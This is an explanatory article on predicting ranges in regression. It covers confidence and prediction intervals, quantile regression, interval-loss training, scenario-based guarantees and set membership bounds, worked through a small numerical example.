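# Predicting a range instead of a number: set-valued regression, its calibration, and the cost of exact bounds

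## What it means for a model to predict a range

In statistics and machine learning, regression means predicting a number, such as the price of a house or tomorrow's demand for electricity. A regression model takes a description of a case (the input) and estimates the unknown quantity (the output). An analyst fits the model to training data, which are cases where both the input and the output are known, and then applies it to new cases.

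Most regression models return one number per case, called a point prediction, which usually estimates the average output among cases with that input. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) points out that a single number doesn't show how much confidence it deserves. *pintervals* (2026), a paper on a software package for prediction intervals, uses the example of predicting the expected number of deaths from armed conflict in a given country and month. An estimate of 40 could describe a country where the toll barely changes from month to month or one where most months have few deaths and a few have very many, and an aid agency would prepare differently for each.

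A point prediction also doesn't show whether another model with similar accuracy would have predicted something different. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested 19 neural-network designs on 11 datasets and found that models with almost the same accuracy often produced very different forecasts, with some predicting a rise where others predicted a fall.

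A model can instead return a prediction set, which contains every output value that the method reports as possible for one input. If the set has no gaps, it is a prediction interval, with a lower and an upper end. Gaps can make sense when, for example, a parcel comes with either the morning van or the evening one, because noon is a poor guess even though it is the average.

Three observations have inputs 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 1.2, 1.8 and 3.3. The model is a straight line through the origin, y = θx, so only the slope θ has to be fitted. Least squares, the standard fitting method, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Here that gives θ = Σxy / Σx² = 14.7 / 14 = 1.05, so the point prediction for a new case with input 4 is 4.2. The known outputs differ from the line by 0.15, −0.30 and 0.15, so the new output is unlikely to be exactly 4.2, and the point prediction doesn't show how far from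 4.2 it might fall.

### The average outcome and the next one

Statisticians use two kinds of interval here, which look alike on a chart. A confidence interval is a range for the average output at input 4, the value one would approach by averaging more and more measurements there. A prediction interval is a range for the next single measurement.

Both calculations assume that the line is the right model and that the errors are independent draws from one normal distribution. The estimated noise variance is the sum of squared errors, 0.135, divided by 2, which is the number of observations (3) minus the number of fitted parameters (1). This gives 0.0675, or a standard deviation of 0.26. The slope is also uncertain, because three other measurements would have given a different one, and at input 4 this contributes a variance of 0.0675 × 4² / 14 = 0.077. The confidence interval uses only this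 variance, while the prediction interval adds the noise variance, for a total of 0.145. The distance from 4.2 to either end of an interval is the square root of its variance multiplied by a factor from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.92 for a 90% interval with so few data. The confidence interval runs from 3.39 to 5.01 and the prediction interval from 3.09 to 5.31.

The confidence and prediction intervals are this close in width only because three points estimate the slope so poorly. With 300 observations spread over the same inputs and the same estimated noise, the confidence interval would be about 0.09 wide and the prediction interval still about 0.86. Penn State's course notes, *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, show that the prediction interval's formula has one extra term for the noise, which no amount of data removes. In their example, the 95% prediction interval for skin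 cancer mortality at 40 degrees north runs from about 111 to 189 deaths per 10 million people. Even if we knew the true average there was 150 and the standard deviation was 20, the interval would still run from 110 to 190.

People confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) describes a contest in which an ordinary boulder slides 100 metres on average and a special one 104, both with a standard deviation of 15.3. After 1,000 slides, the confidence interval for the ordinary boulder reaches about one metre either side of the mean, while the prediction interval runs from 70 to 130. The special boulder wins only 57% of the time. Participants who saw confidence intervals offered more money for the special boulder, and rated its chances higher, than those who saw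 prediction intervals. Training does not seem to prevent this mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues) reports significant overestimates among medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty.

A confidence interval and a prediction interval can appear to contradict each other. Suppose 1% of untreated patients recover and 3% of treated ones do. A large enough trial will establish an average benefit of two percentage points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Yet a result in *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) implies that a 95% prediction interval for the effect on one patient can consist of the single value zero, because at least 96% of patients would have the same outcome with or without treatment.

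### Noise and ignorance

The two variances in the calculation above correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds in both cases, but could resolve only the uncertainty about the word by looking it up. In the running example, the noise contributes 0.0675 to the variance and the unknown slope contributes 0.077. Slightly more than half of the variance is therefore epistemic, and more data would shrink that part.

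That calculation assumes the relationship is a straight line. Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from what they call model uncertainty, the risk that the true relationship is not among the candidates. The test input of 4 lies beyond the observed inputs, so the data cannot show whether the relationship bends just after 3, and the figure of 0.077 does not account for that possibility.

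The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding an input variable can turn one into the other, since a spread that looked like noise may depend on a variable nobody had recorded. Zhang and Richardson's patients are also hard to classify. If the recovery rates with and without treatment both lie between 5% and 95%, the only valid 95% prediction interval for the individual effect is the whole range from "harmed" to "helped". This holds however large the trial is, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. The uncertainty is surely a lack of knowledge, yet more data of the same kind would not reduce it. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two terms are too few. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for quantities based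 on densities, on variances and on information, and these need not agree. The distinction is still useful for asking why a range is wide, but less useful as a pair of numbers to report.

### Three reasons to call a value possible

A method needs a rule for what goes into the set, and the rules in use rest on quite different reasons.

One reason to keep a value in the range is that some model that fits the data predicts it. The analyst starts with a class of candidate models, discards those that disagree with the data, and collects the remaining models' predictions at the new input. These are the values that the right model might predict, given the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the strictest form, version space learning, which discards a model for a single mistake on the training data. This form fails on the running example because the three points lie on lines through the origin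 with slopes 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, so no single slope fits them all and no models remain.

Noisy data therefore require a tolerance. This can be an assumed limit on the noise, which leaves a feasible set of models, or a limit on how much worse than the best model a candidate may do, which leaves a Rashomon set. The range also depends on the model class. Allowing curves as well as straight lines, with the same data and noise limit, can widen the range but never narrow it. Because the range covers model predictions, it is closer to a confidence interval than to a prediction interval. Unless one adds the noise back, the next measurement can fall outside the range even when the set contains the right model.

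A value may also be included in the set because a statistical test does not reject it. To test a value y, one adds the pair (4, y) to the data and checks whether y is too surprising given the other observations. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the textbook prediction interval this way. In the running example, the test statistic is the distance between y and 4.2, divided by 0.38, the square root of 0.145. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, called the miscoverage level α. For α = 0.1, the test rejects any value whose statistic exceeds 2.92. It therefore keeps 5, whose statistic is 2.1, and rejects 5.5, whose statistic is 3.4. The values it keeps are those from 3.09 to 5.31.

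If the test wrongly rejects the true output at most 10% of the time, the set is guaranteed to leave it out at most 10% of the time. Conformal prediction builds the set the same way, but uses a test that does not require normally distributed noise.

A value may also count as possible if it lies between two estimated quantiles of the outcome. The 5% quantile at a given input is the value that 5% of outcomes there fall below, so a model that estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles produces a 90% interval. This interval estimates where the middle 90% of outcomes lies at that input, and it can be lopsided, or wider for some inputs than for others. Its accuracy depends on the two quantile estimates, and Dewolf and colleagues warn that the relevant quantiles often lie in the tails, where data are sparse. With three observations, none of them at input 4, an estimate of the 5% quantile there is mostly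 extrapolation.

These rules can give different answers for the same value. An output of 5.2 passes the test, but a line through the origin would need a slope of 1.3 to reach it, which is steeper than the line through any of the three points. A range built from the predictions of plausible lines might well exclude it. The two results are compatible because 5.2 would be an unusual prediction but not an especially unusual measurement.

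### Coverage and width

Coverage is the probability that the set reported for x contains the true value y, for a randomly drawn case (x, y). A method is valid when its coverage is at least the promised 1 − α. The term "valid" applies only to methods, so a single value inside a set is called "possible" instead. The width of an interval is its upper end minus its lower end, and the width of a method is the average over cases.

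Neither coverage nor width means much alone. The interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value, so it has perfect coverage and is valid at every α, but it gives no information about that value. A method can even achieve exactly 90% coverage by randomly returning the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Gammerman and Vovk (2008) write in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* that "truth can be uninformative and so useless". Width alone is also a poor measure, because an interval from 4.2 to 4.2 has width zero but will practically never contain the true value of an output that varies continuously. It makes more sense to compare methods with equal coverage, where the narrower interval is more informative. The interval score does something similar by combining width and misses in a single number.

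### What "bounds" can mean

Someone who asks for reliable bounds on a prediction may be concerned with the statistical problem of how sure we can be that the range contains the true value. They may instead be concerned with the computational problem of how much work it takes to find the ends of the range once the range is defined.

For the straight line, a formula gives both ends of the range, but in general the computation is not trivial. Gammerman and Vovk note that a method that tests every candidate output faces infinitely many candidates, so it needs a way to avoid trying them one by one. Dewolf and colleagues add that conformal prediction in its original form generally required repeating all the calculations, including training the model, for every data point.

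A bound on a range can be exact, outer or inner, a distinction that has nothing to do with probability. An exact bound is the true end of the range as defined. An outer bound provably lies at or beyond the true end, so the range it gives may be too wide. An inner bound is an end found by searching, and the true end may lie further out.

If an analyst accepts every slope θ from 0.9 to 1.2, the exact range of predictions at input 4 is 3.6 to 4.8. Trying the slopes 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 gives inner bounds of 4.0 and 4.4. A program could compute outer bounds by writing the prediction as 5θ − θ and bounding each term separately. Since 5θ lies between 4.5 and 6 and θ between 0.9 and 1.2, it would bound the difference between 3.3 and 5.1. These bounds are correct but loose, because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same θ. Nobody would write 4θ this way, but neural networks reuse many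 quantities in later calculations, which can loosen bounds for the same reason.

The exact range is often infeasible to compute for realistic models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that the complete set of good models can be computed for linear models and sparse decision trees. Its experiments instead use a collection of models from several learning algorithms, and the spread of their predictions is an inner bound on the exact range.

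Albini and colleagues prove that, for squared error, two models whose average losses are within a tolerance ε of the best achievable loss L* can differ on a single forecast by at most 2√(TH(L* + ε)), where T is the number of starting dates and H the number of steps ahead. The tolerance caps only the total error, all of which could in principle fall on one forecast. With 100 starting dates, 24 steps and a permitted mean squared error of 1, the limit is about 98, compared with a typical error of 1. Albini and colleagues also show that the limit is exact if the model class is flexible enough to produce every pattern of errors with a permitted loss. For a less flexible class, it is an upper bound on the largest possible difference, and the disagreement among trained models is a lower bound.

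How the bounds are approximated affects the statistical guarantee. Outer bounds preserve it, because widening a valid set cannot lower its coverage, but they make the range wider. Inner bounds may exclude values that belong to the set, which can break the guarantee. Even exact bounds do not protect against a wrong assumption. The endpoints 3.09 and 5.31 are correct to two decimals, but if the true relationship bends after 3, the next measurement may still fall well outside them.

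## Training a model to output the two ends of the range

The most direct way to get a range is to fit a model with two outputs, one for each end. The analyst then has to choose a loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Squared error is unsuitable because it would pull both outputs towards the average.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression, a method from the 1970s, fits each end as a quantile, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% interval. The method uses the pinball loss. If the model predicts q and the output turns out to be y, the loss at quantile level τ is

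τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.95, the pinball loss is 0.95 for a prediction q that is one unit too low and 0.05 for one that is one unit too high. Suppose we raise q by a small amount δ. The loss falls by 0.95δ for every output above q and rises by 0.05δ for every output below it. The two effects balance when there are 19 times as many outputs below q as above it, which makes q the 95% quantile. The same argument works for any τ, and at τ = 0.5 it gives the median. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, the function with the lowest expected pinball loss is the true quantile at every input.

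In the running example, the line through the origin with the lowest pinball loss at τ = 0.95 has slope 1.2, and the one at τ = 0.05 has slope 0.9. The 90% interval at input 4 therefore runs from 3.6 to 4.8. A 70% or 99% interval would have the same ends, because three points are too few to distinguish those quantiles.

The two lines meet at input 0, and for negative inputs the "95%" line lies below the "5%" line, which is called quantile crossing. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, and curves fitted by a neural network can cross in many places. An analyst can swap the ends wherever they are in the wrong order, or have the model output a lower end and a width that cannot be negative. Both repairs correct the order of the ends without making the quantiles more accurate.

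### Why fitted quantiles miss too often

Quantile regression reaches its target coverage as the data grow, provided that the number of input variables stays fixed. With realistic amounts of data it tends to fall short. Bai and colleagues studied an upper quantile in a linear model with d input variables and n training cases, where the straight-line assumption is correct. For small d/n, the share of new outputs below the fitted quantile is roughly

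τ − (τ − ½) · d/n.

With ten training cases per variable, a fitted 90% quantile therefore covers about 86% of new cases. The shortfall comes mainly from errors in the coefficients, which make the fitted line too high at some inputs and too low at others. These errors do not cancel out, because outputs become sparser further into the upper tail. Raising the line therefore adds less coverage than lowering it by the same amount removes.

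Flexible models fall much further short of their target coverage. Bai and colleagues fitted 90% upper quantiles on six real datasets. Linear models covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of the test cases, while networks with 512 units per layer covered between 63% and 88%. Even with 12,524 training cases, coverage on a medical spending dataset was only 73%. When they trained only the last layer of the same network, coverage was at least 88% on every dataset.

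In the extreme case, a linear model with far more variables than training cases can fit every training output exactly. Bai and colleagues show that gradient descent on the pinball loss then converges to the same function for every τ, with coverage near 50% if the noise is symmetric. The lower and upper ends of the interval would therefore coincide.

One remedy is to request a higher quantile than the one wanted. By the formula above, an analyst with ten cases per variable should request about 94.4% to get 90%. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) chooses the level from the data instead. It checks how often a training case exceeds a quantile fitted to all the others, and picks the level at which this happens as often as it should. This would normally take one refit per training case, but the paper shows how to get all the results in the time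 of a single fit. In its simulations with 300 cases, uncorrected quantile regression with 90 variables missed more than twice as often as intended. Adjusting the level fixed the problem up to about one variable per ten cases. Beyond that, even a level close to 100% was too low, and the method also had to penalize large coefficients. Conformal prediction can also correct the quantiles, using held-out data.

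### Trading width against coverage

An interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles leaves out 5% of outputs at each end, which makes it wider than necessary when outputs are skewed. In *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, Su, Ting and Ansel (2018) predicted resale prices of internet domain names, which had a median of $1,000 and a mean of almost $2,000. Most sales are cheap and close together in price, so the narrowest interval with a given coverage would include more of the cheap sales and fewer of the expensive ones.

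A network can instead learn both ends from a loss that rewards narrow intervals and penalizes insufficient coverage. Khosravi and colleagues proposed the first such method, Lower Upper Bound Estimation (LUBE), around 2011. Its loss, as Dewolf and colleagues give it, is

(W / r) · (1 + exp(λ · max(0, (1 − α) − C))),

where W is the average width, r the range of the outputs, C the share of training outputs inside their intervals, and λ the strength of the penalty.

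This loss has two defects. First, because the width multiplies everything else, the loss is zero when all intervals have zero width, however many outputs they miss. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (Pearce, Zaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that training occasionally produced such intervals. Second, C gives no direction to gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. C is a count, and a small change to an interval's end usually leaves the count unchanged. Researchers therefore trained LUBE networks by simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and artificial bee colonies, as *Tube Loss* (2024) recounts.

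Pearce and colleagues replaced the product with a sum:

W_c + λ · n / (α(1 − α)) · max(0, (1 − α) − C)².

Here n is the number of cases in the batch and W_c is the average width of only those intervals that contain their output, since the loss should not reward an interval that has already missed for shrinking further. The sum removes the reward for zero width but still contains the count, which has no slope. In a toy problem with a single trainable weight, gradient descent therefore followed the width term alone and kept shrinking the interval past the best solution. The fix was to replace the yes-or-no test of whether y lies between the ends L and U with a smooth score, σ(s(y − L)) · σ(s(U − y)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and s sets its steepness. On ten benchmark datasets, the resulting intervals were about 10% narrower than those from the best earlier method.

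Pearce and colleagues set the steepness of the smooth score to s = 160, at which an output 0.1 units outside its interval barely moves the interval's end during training. This makes the method robust to outliers, but training then does little to correct an interval that starts far from its output. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) left out the coverage penalty for roughly the first fifth of training so that the other parts of the network could settle. In a fair number of runs, the lower end rose above the upper end and stayed there after the penalty was turned on.

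Su and colleagues avoid the penalty. For each batch of training cases, they stretch or shrink all the intervals by a common factor until exactly the target share of intervals contain the true outputs, and then minimize the rescaled width. The batches must be large because the factor depends on a percentile of the batch, and the network needs some preliminary training to keep it from diverging. After they rescaled both methods to the same coverage, their 90% intervals for domain prices had an average width of $2,756, compared with $3,485 for quantile regression. On a second dataset, of songs' release years, the gain was only about 5%.

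All these losses measure average coverage, so a network can lower its loss by missing more of the cases that would need wide intervals and fewer of the others. Su and colleagues see it as an advantage that the network can use different quantiles for different cases. This reduces the average width, but someone with an unusually noisy case may get an interval that is much less reliable than its stated coverage.

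These intervals also mostly reflect noise in the data. Pearce and colleagues point out that LUBE ignores uncertainty about the model, so they train several networks and combine the resulting intervals to account for it.

### The narrowest band that contains every point

An interval predictor model must meet a stricter requirement, that its range contain every training output. The analyst picks the narrowest band that meets it. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to interval regression in 1990 and to work by Campi and colleagues in 2009.

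Take a band of constant width around a line through the origin. We want the smallest half-width h such that every output lies within h of θx:

minimize h, subject to −h ≤ y − θx ≤ h for each training point.

The objective and the constraints are all linear in θ and h, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly even with many thousands of points. Here we can solve it by hand. The second point is below the line and the third is above it, and both lie on the edges of the best band. This gives 2θ − 1.8 = h and 3.3 − 3θ = h, so θ = 1.02 and h = 0.24. The first point is 0.18 above the line, which is inside the band. At input 4 the line predicts 4.08, and the range is 3.84 to 4.32.

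This range is 0.48 wide, while the textbook 90% prediction interval, from 3.09 to 5.31, is 2.22 wide. The range also depends on the shape of the band. If the slope is uncertain instead, the band widens with the input. The narrowest set of slopes that covers every point then runs from 0.9 to 1.2, and the range at 4 becomes 3.6 to 4.8, the same as from quantile regression. Lützow and colleagues give a linear program that allows both kinds of spread, and the analyst sets a weight to decide between them.

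For neural networks, the constraints are no longer linear or even convex. One option is to train the network to minimize its largest error, then use that error as the half-width of every predicted range. Lützow and colleagues instead approximate a trained network by a linear function of the uncertainties they add to it, which makes the problem a linear program again.

### A guarantee from counting support points

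The band was chosen to contain all three training points, so the fact that it does is little evidence that it will contain the next one. The scenario approach, a theory of optimization under randomly drawn constraints, can be used to estimate how often such a band will contain new outputs. It relies on support points, which *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) defines as points whose removal changes the solution. In the band above, the second and third points are support points. Removing the second would reduce the band's half-width to 0.075, and removing the third would reduce it to 0.20, while removing the first would leave the band unchanged.

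A fourth observation from the same source as the other three falls outside the band exactly when adding it would change the band, that is, when it is a support point of the new set of four. Two of the four points are support points, and each of the four is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a miss is 2/4. On average, then, a band that contains all three training points contains only half of new points. With d support points among n + 1 observations, the same argument gives an average miscoverage of d/(n + 1).

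Some training sets give much better bands than others, and the scenario theorem limits how often the result is bad. For a convex problem with d fitted parameters and n training points, it states that

P(coverage ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. Coverage here refers to new cases, for a band that is already fixed, while the outer probability refers to the draw of the training set.

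The band in the example has two parameters, the slope and the half-width. For n = 3 and α = 0.1, the sum is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so the theorem guarantees 90% coverage with a probability of only 2.8%. With 46 observations, the probability exceeds 95%. A band with ten parameters would need roughly 150 observations to reach that level.

The number of parameters enters the formula because it limits the number of support points. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes that a convex problem with d parameters has at most d support points. If there are always exactly d, as with this line, the inequality becomes an equality, according to *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019). If there are fewer, the band is more reliable than the formula's guarantee.

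The theorem requires independent observations from one unchanging distribution, convex constraints, a unique best solution, and support points that alone would give the same solution as the full dataset. It does not require normal noise or a straight-line relationship. If the true relationship is curved, the band has to be wide enough to contain the curve, and the guarantee still holds. However, the guarantee applies only to new cases whose inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it does not cover an input of 4 chosen because it lies beyond the data.

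A single outlier can make the whole band much wider, and with unbounded noise the band keeps growing as data accumulate. Analysts therefore often discard some points, and Lützow and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows this. If the analyst discards k points, the sum runs to k + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(k + d − 1, k), which weakens the guarantee.

### Graded ranges

The methods described so far put each value either inside or outside the range. Denœux's *Quantifying Prediction Uncertainty in Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets* introduces ENNreg, a neural network that instead gives each value a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. The network has three outputs: the most plausible value μ, a variance σ² for the noise, and a precision h that reflects how much the network has learned about the region around the input.

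The network stores several typical inputs, called prototypes, each with its own linear prediction. It weights each prediction by its precision, which decreases as the new input gets farther from the prototype. Far from every prototype, h falls to zero and all values become fully possible. To get an ordinary range, a user can take the interval around μ to which the network assigns, say, a 90% degree of belief. Denœux (2026), in *Quantification of Prediction Uncertainty using Random Fuzzy Sets*, argues that users can interpret such summaries without knowing the underlying theory.

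ENNreg was among the most accurate of nine methods on seven of ten datasets. Its belief intervals should contain the true value at least as often as their degree of belief, but they don't always. On a concrete-strength dataset, they did so too rarely until Denœux multiplied h by 0.1. On two other datasets they were too wide, so he doubled h. On a wine-quality dataset, intervals from μ and σ² alone were sufficient, so the third output, h, added nothing useful.

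### Learning when not to answer

Sometimes a model should abstain and pass a hard case to a person. Rubi and Katz found that abstaining whenever the interval is wide rejects the wrong cases. On 18 tabular datasets, they measured how well width separates intervals that miss the true output from those that contain it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Width scored 0.38, worse than chance, because wide intervals miss less often. It was better at identifying large errors in the point prediction, scoring 0.72.

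The SelPI method trains a network to output an interval, a point prediction inside it, and two scores. One score is trained on intervals that miss the true value and the other on errors in the point prediction. The network answers only if both scores are high enough. The score trained on misses reached 0.79 on the same scale.

When the network answered about 70% of cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value 94.6% of the time on the median dataset, compared with 88.7% under the width rule. Its intervals were slightly wider, but the reduction in misses outweighed the extra width, and the interval score was better on all 18 datasets. The advantage nearly disappeared on a large dataset for estimating age from face photographs, where the noise varied little between cases. Coverage is also not guaranteed for the cases the network answers, and on the wine-quality data only 81% of those intervals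 contained the true value.

### What these methods cost

Fitting the model takes most of the computation. For linear models, both quantile regression and finding the narrowest band are linear programs, so software can find the best solution exactly. Training a network isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss. Once the model is fitted, each new prediction takes little computation. Gibbs and colleagues note that a fitted linear quantile needs only one inner product, which is the sum of each input multiplied by its coefficient. A network needs a single forward pass, the same calculation that would produce a point prediction.

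Training takes more compute if the user wants several kinds of range. Su and colleagues trained a separate network for each coverage level. This gave narrower intervals on domain prices, where a network trained for 70% coverage, with its intervals stretched to reach 90%, gave intervals averaging $3,715, about a third wider than those from a network trained for 90%. SelPI needs a new model for each share of cases the user wants it to answer, and an ensemble multiplies the compute for both training and prediction by the number of networks.

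The model outputs the two ends of the range directly, so finding them exactly at prediction time doesn't require searching a larger set of values or models. Interval arithmetic and similar tools are needed only to bound how far those outputs could move over a whole region of inputs.

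## Ranges from every model that fits the data

The methods above train a model to output both ends of the range. The alternative is to collect the point predictions of every model that fits the data acceptably. If F is the set of acceptable models and x is the new input, the range runs from

min f(x) to max f(x), over all models f in F.

Finding the range requires solving two optimization problems, one for each end. The rule that decides which models are in F determines how wide the range is and how hard it is to compute.

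### Noise with a known limit

Version space learning, which requires an exact fit, leaves no lines in the running example. If we instead assume that every measurement lies within 0.5 of the true line, a slope θ is acceptable when |y − θx| ≤ 0.5 for each observation. The point (1, 1.2) allows slopes from 0.7 to 1.7, the point (2, 1.8) allows 0.65 to 1.15, and the point (3, 3.3) allows 0.933 to 1.267. The feasible set contains the slopes allowed by all three points, which run from 0.933 to 1.15. At input 4, the line's value therefore lies between 3.73 and 4.60. A new measurement there could be off by another 0.5, so it lies between 3.23 and 5.10.

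Control engineers call this method set membership estimation. Xu and Li (2026), in *Set Membership Estimation for Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits*, point out that the feasible set is certain to contain the true parameters if the noise never exceeds the assumed limit, whereas a confidence interval contains them only with high probability. This remains true if the limit is larger than necessary.

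The data can show that an assumed noise limit is too small. If the noise is at most 0.2, the second point requires a slope of at most 1.0 and the third a slope of at least 1.033. No line meets both requirements, so either the noise is larger or the relationship is not a line through the origin. The smallest noise limit that any such line can meet is 0.24, the half-width of the narrowest band around all three points. At that limit, only the slope 1.02 fits, and the range at input 4 shrinks to the single value 4.08. A very narrow range can therefore mean either that the data determine the line precisely or that the assumed limit is barely large enough.

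More data narrow the range when some errors come close to the limit. If a measurement is too high by almost 0.5, nearly every line below the true one misses it by more than 0.5 and is ruled out. Xu and Li cite results that the feasible set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n when errors regularly come this close to the limit, compared with 1/√n for a confidence interval. If the limit is too loose, the range stops shrinking early. Suppose the true errors never exceed 0.3, the analyst assumes 0.5, and all inputs lie between 1 and 3. A slope within 0.067 of the true one then never misses a measurement by more than 0.5, so the range at input 4 stays at least 0.53 wide no matter how many observations are added.

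### A limit on the total noise

Eising and Cortés (2025), in *Set-valued regression and cautious suboptimization*, use the term set-valued regression for finding all parameters that agree with the data up to a noise limit. They assume that the unknown function is a weighted sum of known functions, such as 1, x and x², and they limit the errors jointly. In the simplest version, the squared errors may add up to at most q. The ends of the range then have a closed form, which for a line through the origin is

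θ̂x ± √((q − S) · x² / Σxᵢ²),

where θ̂ is the least-squares slope and S is its sum of squared errors. With more parameters, a matrix expression replaces x² / Σxᵢ².

If three errors are each at most 0.5, their squares add up to at most 0.75. Setting q = 0.75 gives 4.2 ± 0.84 at input 4, or 3.36 to 5.04, which is almost twice as wide as the range from the separate limits. The extra width comes from slopes such as 0.85, which misses the three points by 0.35, 0.10 and 0.75. It breaks the separate limit on the third point, but its squared errors total 0.695, which is within q.

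Eising and Cortés use these ranges to choose an input with a low output, such as a controller setting with a low cost. Their cautious rule picks the input whose range has the lowest upper end, so that even the worst surviving model predicts an acceptable result. Suppose the outputs in the running example are costs, and a contractor offers to do the job at input 4 for 4.5. The least-squares estimate of 4.2 favours refusing the offer, but the cautious rule favours accepting it, because one surviving line predicts a cost of 5.04.

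In their simulation, the unknown function is 1 + z₁² + z₂², which has its minimum of 1 at the origin. They took four very noisy measurements at and around the point (3, 3). Least squares extrapolated from these to an estimate of 63.99 at the origin, far above the true value. The cautious rule, which was restricted to inputs between the measured ones, found a point where every function that fit the data was at most 16.74. The true value there was 13.48, but least squares estimated 11.44, so an engineer who trusted that estimate would have expected too low a value.

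The procedure can then measure near the chosen point, discard more functions, and choose again. The guaranteed upper bound never rises from one step to the next. Eising and Cortés prove that the expected width of the range falls to zero if the noise is random and spread evenly over the permitted set. When they instead applied the same noise at every step, the search stopped near (0.15, 0.15), and the upper bound stayed above the true minimum.

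Xu and Li instead act on the most favourable surviving model. They study repeated choices, such as which message to send a phone user to encourage walking, with the user's step count as the reward. An option with a wide range may be very good, and trying it produces data that narrow the range. A range of surviving models can therefore support caution when a bad outcome is harmful, or exploration when it only provides information.

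### Curves with a limit on their size

A weighted sum of a few known functions may be too rigid. But if any curve is acceptable, the data don't limit the output at input 4, since a curve can pass near the three points and then go anywhere. Some other restriction on the curve therefore has to replace the straight line.

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, use a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs are tied together. Each kernel comes with a norm, a number that grows as a curve becomes larger or more wiggly. They assume known limits Γ_f on the norm of the true curve f and Γ_w on the norm of the noise w. The upper end of the range at a new input x is the solution of

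maximize f(x), subject to f(xᵢ) + w(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every observation, ‖f‖² ≤ Γ_f² and ‖w‖² ≤ Γ_w².

In the simplest case ‖w‖² is the sum of squared errors, as in set-valued regression. The search runs over infinitely many possible curves, so a computer cannot try them directly. Lahr and colleagues first merge the two limits into one:

‖f‖² + ‖w‖² / σ² ≤ Γ_f² + Γ_w² / σ².

Any curve that respects both limits also respects the merged one, so the maximum of the merged problem is at least as high and gives an outer bound. Its closed-form solution is m + βs, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation from Gaussian process regression, a common way of fitting curves with error bars, with noise of variance σ². The multiplier β is the square root of what remains of the merged allowance after subtracting the smallest norm that can fit the data. Lahr and colleagues prove that the lowest of these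 outer bounds, over all values of σ, is the exact bound, so it can be found by searching over σ alone.

In the running example, the models are lines through the origin, the kernel is xx′, and the norm is the size of the slope. Suppose the slope is at most 1.1 and the squared errors total at most 0.75. The exact upper end at input 4 is then 4.40. Merging the two limits gives 4.84 with σ² = 1 and 4.50 with σ² = 10, and the bound falls to 4.40 as σ² grows further. Stopping the search over σ² early makes the range somewhat wider, but the guarantee still holds.

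Limiting each error separately gives a narrower range here too. Lahr and colleagues compare their method with one by Scharnhorst and colleagues that does this. The Scharnhorst method requires solving a constrained convex program that has more variables as the number of observations grows, and the result is a guaranteed bound only if the solver reaches the optimum.

In the experiment, Lahr and colleagues drew random curves and between 1 and 1,000 observations with errors of at most 0.01, repeating each setting 1,000 times. They compared their bounds with standard bounds that hold with 99% probability. Their range was much narrower than the probabilistic one when there were few observations, but with many it stopped narrowing while the probabilistic one kept shrinking. The limit on total noise has to grow with the number of observations, which cancels the benefit of having more. If we repeat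 the three observations of the running example a hundred times, q, S and Σxᵢ² all grow a hundredfold, and the range at input 4 is still 3.36 to 5.04.

The probabilistic bound shrinks because it assumes independent errors that average out to zero. If an instrument always reads slightly high, that assumption fails and the shrinking range is misleading. The exact bound still holds with such a bias, but only if the kernel is right and the limit on the norm is correct. Lahr and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners usually choose both empirically.

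### Abstaining when the surviving models disagree

A learner can also use the surviving models to decide whether to predict. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. The learner must either predict to within a set tolerance or abstain, and it sees the true output only when it abstains. It succeeds if, with high probability, all its predictions are accurate and it abstains at most a polynomial number of times.

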